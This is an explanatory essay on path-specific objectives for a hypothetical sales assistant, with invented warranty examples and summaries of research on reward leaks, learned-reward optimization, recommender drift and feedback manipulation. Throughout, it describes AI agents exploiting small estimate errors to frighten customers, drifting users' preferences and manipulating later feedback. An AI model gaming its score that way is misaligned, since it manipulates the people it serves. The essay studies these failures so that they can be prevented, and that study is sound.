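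Houlihan and colleagues (2023) built separate variables into their model in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*. They studied a television game in which two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they share the money. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything.

Their program first infers what a player wanted and expected from the choice the player made. It then calculates *appraisals*, which evaluate the outcome against those wants and expectations (for example, how much worse the outcome was than the player had hoped). Finally, it uses the appraisals to predict emotions such as guilt, envy and disappointment. The predictions matched the emotions human observers attributed to the players.

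The program's designers gave it distinct variables for beliefs, desires and emotions. But the observers may have been wrong about what the players felt, so their agreement doesn't show that the variables are accurate. The program also predicts how people will feel about a result, which is a different task from determining whether a feeling caused a decision.

If emotions depend on appraisals, the shop's problem becomes harder. A customer would fear a flooded kitchen partly because they had come to believe that leaks were common, so belief would be a recanting witness even after a single message.

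### Inferring mental states from stories and conversations

Researchers also test language models on *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone believes, wants or feels. These tests come closest to measuring whether a model can tell mental states apart, because the questions often name the kind of state to infer, such as a belief or an emotion. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which characters played by language models state their thoughts before each line of dialogue. Even strong models were worse than people at inferring the characters' mental states, especially when a character believed something false.

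In this test, the right answer is a thought that a language model wrote for a character. Real customers provide no such record, and they may have feelings they wouldn't put into words. Passing a test designed for people may also mean something different for a machine. *Agentic Large Language Models* adds that these tests usually measure whether a model can predict mental states, not whether it can adapt its own behavior to them.

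A model can even infer a belief correctly and fail to use it. *SimpleToM* (Gu et al., 2024) tested models on stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a can of chips without knowing that they are moldy. The models usually recognized that the shopper didn't know about the mold, but were much worse at predicting that she would buy the chips. A correct answer about fear would therefore not show that an assistant used fear as a variable when it predicted sales.

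### Looking inside the model

Researchers can test that more directly by examining a system's internal activity. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model, and when they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

The shop could look for a similar representation of fear in its assistant by training a small program, called a *probe*, to read customers' fear from the assistant's internal activity. But the researchers in the Othello study knew where every piece was, while the shop would have to train its probe on uncertain labels, such as customers' own reports. Richens and colleagues also warn that training a probe on labels may leave it unclear whether the knowledge lies in the system, the probe or both.

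The shop could check this further with an experiment. It would lower the supposed fear variable inside the assistant and record how many fewer purchases the assistant then predicted. It would also give a random half of real customers a calming exercise before they decided whether to buy. If the predicted and actual changes matched for several stories and several ways of calming people, the variable would probably correspond to something in the customers that those exercises reduce. If they didn't match, the shop should not use the variable to hold fear at its baseline, though the assistant might still predict ordinary sales well.

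## What happens when an agent optimizes against an imperfect estimate

Suppose the assistant's inference variable passes such tests almost perfectly but still responds slightly to fear. For every 10 points that a message adds to sales through fear, the estimate credits 1 point to inference. A shop that only wanted to describe last month's sales could tolerate this error. But an assistant that chooses messages by their estimated effect through inference will favor the messages whose estimates the error inflates most.

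### A leak of one tenth

In an invented example, 10% of a shop's customers buy the warranty after the plain statement. An honest message, a table of true failure rates, raises that by 10 percentage points, all through inference. A frightening message raises it by 2 points through inference and 85 through fear. The score includes a tenth of the effect through fear, so the honest message scores 10 and the frightening one scores 2 + 0.1 × 85 = 10.5. The assistant therefore sends the frightening message, and the true effect through inference falls from 10 points to 2.

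The same estimate can have a small average error. Suppose the shop checks it on 1,000 messages, of which 999 add 5 points through fear and the other is the frightening one. The error is 0.5 points for each ordinary message and 8.5 for the frightening one, so the average error is only 0.51. But the assistant sends every customer the frightening message, which has the largest error.

The largest acceptable leak depends on what the designer wants to protect. For these two messages, the honest one still scores higher with any leak below 8/85, or 9.4%. More generally, if the messages' effects through fear differ by at most 100 points, a 1% leak can reduce influence through inference by at most 1 point.

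However, even the smallest leak rewards the assistant for frightening customers. If two messages teach customers the same amount, a leak of 0.1% still gives the more frightening one a higher score. An estimate that slightly penalized fear would avoid this, but it would reward the assistant for keeping customers calm, perhaps by leaving out alarming facts.

A leak gives the assistant an incentive to frighten people, because the score counts the fear that a message causes as inference. The inaccurate baseline values that Farquhar and colleagues discuss do not create this incentive.

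### More messages to choose from

Suppose that one in every 1,000 messages the assistant could write is like the frightening one, and that none of the others scores above 10. If the assistant considers 10 messages at random, it has about a 1% chance of finding a frightening one and picking it. With 100 messages the chance is about 10%, with 1,000 it is about 63%, and with 10,000 it is nearly certain. A language model can draft thousands of versions of a sales message with little compute.

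A larger choice should also contain better honest messages. To allow for this, suppose instead that effects through inference vary between messages with a standard deviation of 3 points, and effects through fear with a standard deviation of 20. Both follow normal distributions, and they are independent. With a 10% leak, the highest-scoring message differs from an average message as follows:

| Messages considered | Extra effect through inference, in points | Extra effect through fear, in points |
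|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.8 | 17 |
| 100 | 6.3 | 28 |
| 1,000 | 8.1 | 36 |
| 10,000 | 9.6 | 43 |

With a perfect estimate and 1,000 messages, the assistant would gain 9.7 points through inference and, on average, nothing extra through fear. The leak reduces the gain through inference by less than 2 points but adds 36 points of influence through fear. A designer who monitored only how much customers learned might not notice the problem.

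*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general theorem behind such examples, for agents that maximize a reward function learned from data. An agent's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible result under the true reward. A sufficiently low average error in the learned reward guarantees low regret. But for any fixed average error above zero, there are realistic sets of data for which the agent can end up with high regret.

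A shorter account, also called *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, explains that a low average error guarantees accuracy only in situations that the data cover well. Optimization can move the agent into situations that were rare in the data, where it exploits errors in the learned reward. Fluri and colleagues found that similar problems remain when developers penalize an agent for moving far from a reference policy, a common practice when training language models on human feedback. The theorem shows that these failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

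*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* concludes that a stand-in for the true reward must meet strict standards before it is safe to optimize. It suggests using learned rewards to help train an agent, not to specify what the agent should maximize.

### Acting as if to frighten people

A path-specific objective can fail even if the shop measures belief and fear perfectly. If an excluded variable is correlated with whatever the agent is rewarded for, the agent may act just as it would if it were manipulating that variable on purpose. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman raised this objection in 2021, and Farquhar and colleagues discuss it.

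Their example is a mobile game in which an AI chooses opponents for new players. If a beginner loses to a strong player who carries an expensive mace, the beginner overrates the mace and buys one. To prevent this, the designer tells the AI to predict purchases as if the beginner's opinion of the weapons had not changed. But the fight also teaches the beginner how to use a mace, and the AI never meets a player who has learned this without also overrating the mace.

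Two models then fit the AI's data equally well, one in which players buy the mace because they overrate it and another in which they buy it because they know how to use it. An AI that adopts the second model still predicts a sale with the player's opinion held fixed, so it arranges the same fight.

This violates the positivity assumption. If every story that teaches customers about leaks also frightens them, the shop has no record of what informed but calm customers do. The assistant has to extrapolate, and may do so in favor of the alarming story.

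The researchers behind the incentive theory agreed that an agent can still influence a variable after losing its incentive to control it. They replied that their concept covers only changes that help the agent reach its goal, and that other changes are side effects. To stress the difference, they renamed the concept from "control incentive", the term used by Carey and colleagues, to "instrumental control incentive" in the later paper by Everitt and colleagues. Armstrong thought the danger was greater than the phrase "side effect" suggests, since the agent can learn to behave as if it had aimed at the variable.

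The reply settles what the theorem means, but the customer is equally frightened either way. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines a broader concept, the *impact incentive*. An impact incentive on fear exists if every optimal policy moves fear away from its level under some baseline policy by more than a chosen amount, whether or not the change raises the reward. Carey proves that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when the agent's decision affects both the variable and the reward. The warranty diagram meets this condition even after the designer removes fear from the score.

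Carey also shows that the line between a goal and a side effect can depend on how an observer draws the diagram. Some agents learn to predict each action's long-run reward and take the action with the highest prediction. If the observer counts the whole system as the agent, the agent has an incentive to shape its future surroundings. If the observer counts only the part that picks the highest prediction, any change to those surroundings is a side effect. The machine is the same in both descriptions, and its harmful effects may be just as finely tuned to its objective when they are classed as side effects.

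### Drift without an incentive

For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is also *stable*, meaning actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it.

Their recommender simulation, which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike had designed earlier, shows what happens without stability. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more loyal to the service, and all users become more interested in whatever topics they see. Neural networks learn to predict clicks, and every 10 steps the most successful networks replace the least successful. In the path-specific version, the score that decides which networks survive uses baseline preferences instead of the real ones.

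Farquhar and colleagues tried three baselines: the users' starting preferences, the preferences they would develop under random recommendations, and a rule that slightly strengthens each user's favorite topic at every step. Across 100 runs, all three slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts compared with ordinary training, though the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better.

None of the methods stopped users' preferences from drifting. Preferences drifted even when the system recommended articles at random, because seeing a topic was enough to increase a user's interest in it. They drifted faster when a recommender predicted well, because it then showed users the same topics repeatedly. An older method, which kept moving recommenders between groups of users, slowed the drift at first but later increased it by making the recommenders more accurate.

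An assistant that informs people well could frighten them in the same way, because the most useful true account of a leak may be alarming whatever the reason for giving it. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because they already withstand pressure from many directions. A customer's mood during a sales chat is probably easier to change.

### What a designer can do instead

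A designer who can't perfect the estimate can change how the assistant uses it, or check the result in another way. The following scores continue the invented example of the two messages:

| Basis for choosing | Honest message | Frightening message |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated effect through inference | 10 | 10.5 |
| Worst case over models that fit | 10 | 2 |
| Reject messages whose route is unsettled | 10 | Rejected |
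| Exclude the whole person | 0 | 0 |
| Randomly remove the information and measure lost sales | 10 | 2 |
| Count purchases that customers keep the next day | 9.5 | 18.9 |

To score a message by its worst case, the shop uses the lowest effect through inference in any model that fits the data. Suppose it knows only that the leak is between 0 and 10%, and that the effects of the two routes add up to the total, which it has measured with a coin toss. The frightening message, with an estimate of 10.5, could then have an effect through inference anywhere from 2 to 10.5 points. The honest message's estimate equals its total effect, so its effect through inference is 10 points whatever the leak is. The honest message therefore scores 10 and the frightening one scores 2.

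The rule fails if the true model is not among those considered. If the real leak were 20%, the estimate for the frightening message would be 19, but a shop that assumed a leak of at most 10% would calculate a worst case of 11.4. The rule also does not limit fear itself. A message that added 12 points through inference and 70 through fear would beat the honest one even with a perfect estimate.

Worst-case scoring can also make the assistant useless. With bounds from a single uncalibrated quiz, the lowest possible effect through inference is never above zero. The plain statement scores exactly zero because it is the baseline, so no message can beat it, however much it teaches customers.

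### Excluding what cannot be settled

A simpler rule is to reject any message whose effect through inference is too uncertain. If the shop allowed a range of at most 5 points, it would reject the frightening message, whose range is 8.5 points wide. It would also reject valuable messages that were hard to analyze. An assistant that could choose among thousands of messages might still find one whose range was narrow and wrong.

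The designer can apply the same rule to paths. If belief and fear interact, a less strict designer could stop crediting the unsettled path from fear through belief to the purchase. That path was worth 4 of the 20 credited points in the earlier example, which had no interaction.

In a longer conversation, new beliefs can cause fear in later turns. The designer would then have to exclude influence through those beliefs as well, so the assistant would get no credit for what it taught at the start.

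Excluding the whole person gives both messages a score of zero, so the assistant has no reason to frighten or inform people. Farquhar and colleagues tested a partial version of this, excluding preferences but not loyalty.

Even this version needs an estimate that is free of the agent's influence. Carey and colleagues point out that a recommender's click predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. They suggest learning the predictions from users who have each seen only one post, which would leave far less data. The shop would likewise have to learn from customers who had heard only the plain statement.

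Penalizing changes in the customer's fear would limit side effects, but a path-specific objective doesn't limit them. Carey argues that such penalties suit cases where the designer knows how a variable should behave, while path-specific objectives suit cases where the worry is deliberate manipulation. If the penalty compares the distribution of fear in two randomly chosen groups, the shop still has to measure fear, but it doesn't need to know how the same customer would have felt after each message.

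The penalty also gives the assistant an incentive to control customers' fear to keep it near the baseline. If customers arrived worried by a genuine safety recall, the assistant might gain by soothing them. Carey supports this comparison with theory and worked examples, not experiments.

### Testing the message and asking the customer

The shop can also check the assistant's favorite messages with small random experiments. It can leave out the breakdown information for a random half of customers, but it should not tell them that true figures are false. If leaving it out changes only what customers learn, sales after the honest message fall from 20% to 10%, and sales after the frightening one fall only from 97% to 95%. With 200 customers in each half, the standard error of the drop for the frightening message would be about 2 points, which is usually small enough to distinguish a true effect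 of 2 points from the estimated 10.5.

Costello and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on conspiracy beliefs, but they compared a few fixed versions of a chatbot and did not test an agent searching for messages that would pass. Checking 1,000 messages this way would take 400,000 customers, so the shop would probably check only those the assistant wanted to use widely. If the assistant kept trying frightening messages, one would eventually pass by luck.

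Asking customers afterward needs fewer assumptions about the message, but it is a poor score. Suppose 95% of the persuaded customers keep the warranty the next day, while 80% of the frightened ones have calmed down and cancel. After cancellations, the honest message yields 9.5 points of extra sales and the frightening one yields 2 × 0.95 + 85 × 0.2 = 18.9. The frightening message would score lower only if more than 91% of the frightened buyers cancelled.

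The same answers are more useful as a veto. Customers keep 95% of the extra purchases from the honest message but only 22% of those from the frightening one. A shop that required at least 80% would therefore drop the frightening message, however many warranties it sold.

Some manipulated customers would still pass. They may not bother to cancel, or their fear may have become a belief. A veto based on second thoughts would not have stopped the chatbot that promoted sponsored e-books in Salvi and colleagues' experiments, since the people it persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else did.

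An assistant rewarded for the customer's later answer also has an incentive to influence that answer, for example by sending another alarming story just before the shop asks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) is about this kind of risk in language models. The shop can weaken the incentive by having someone else ask the question and keeping the answers out of the assistant's reward. But if the shop keeps replacing assistants until one passes the veto, it is again selecting for good answers, regardless of how the assistant gets them.
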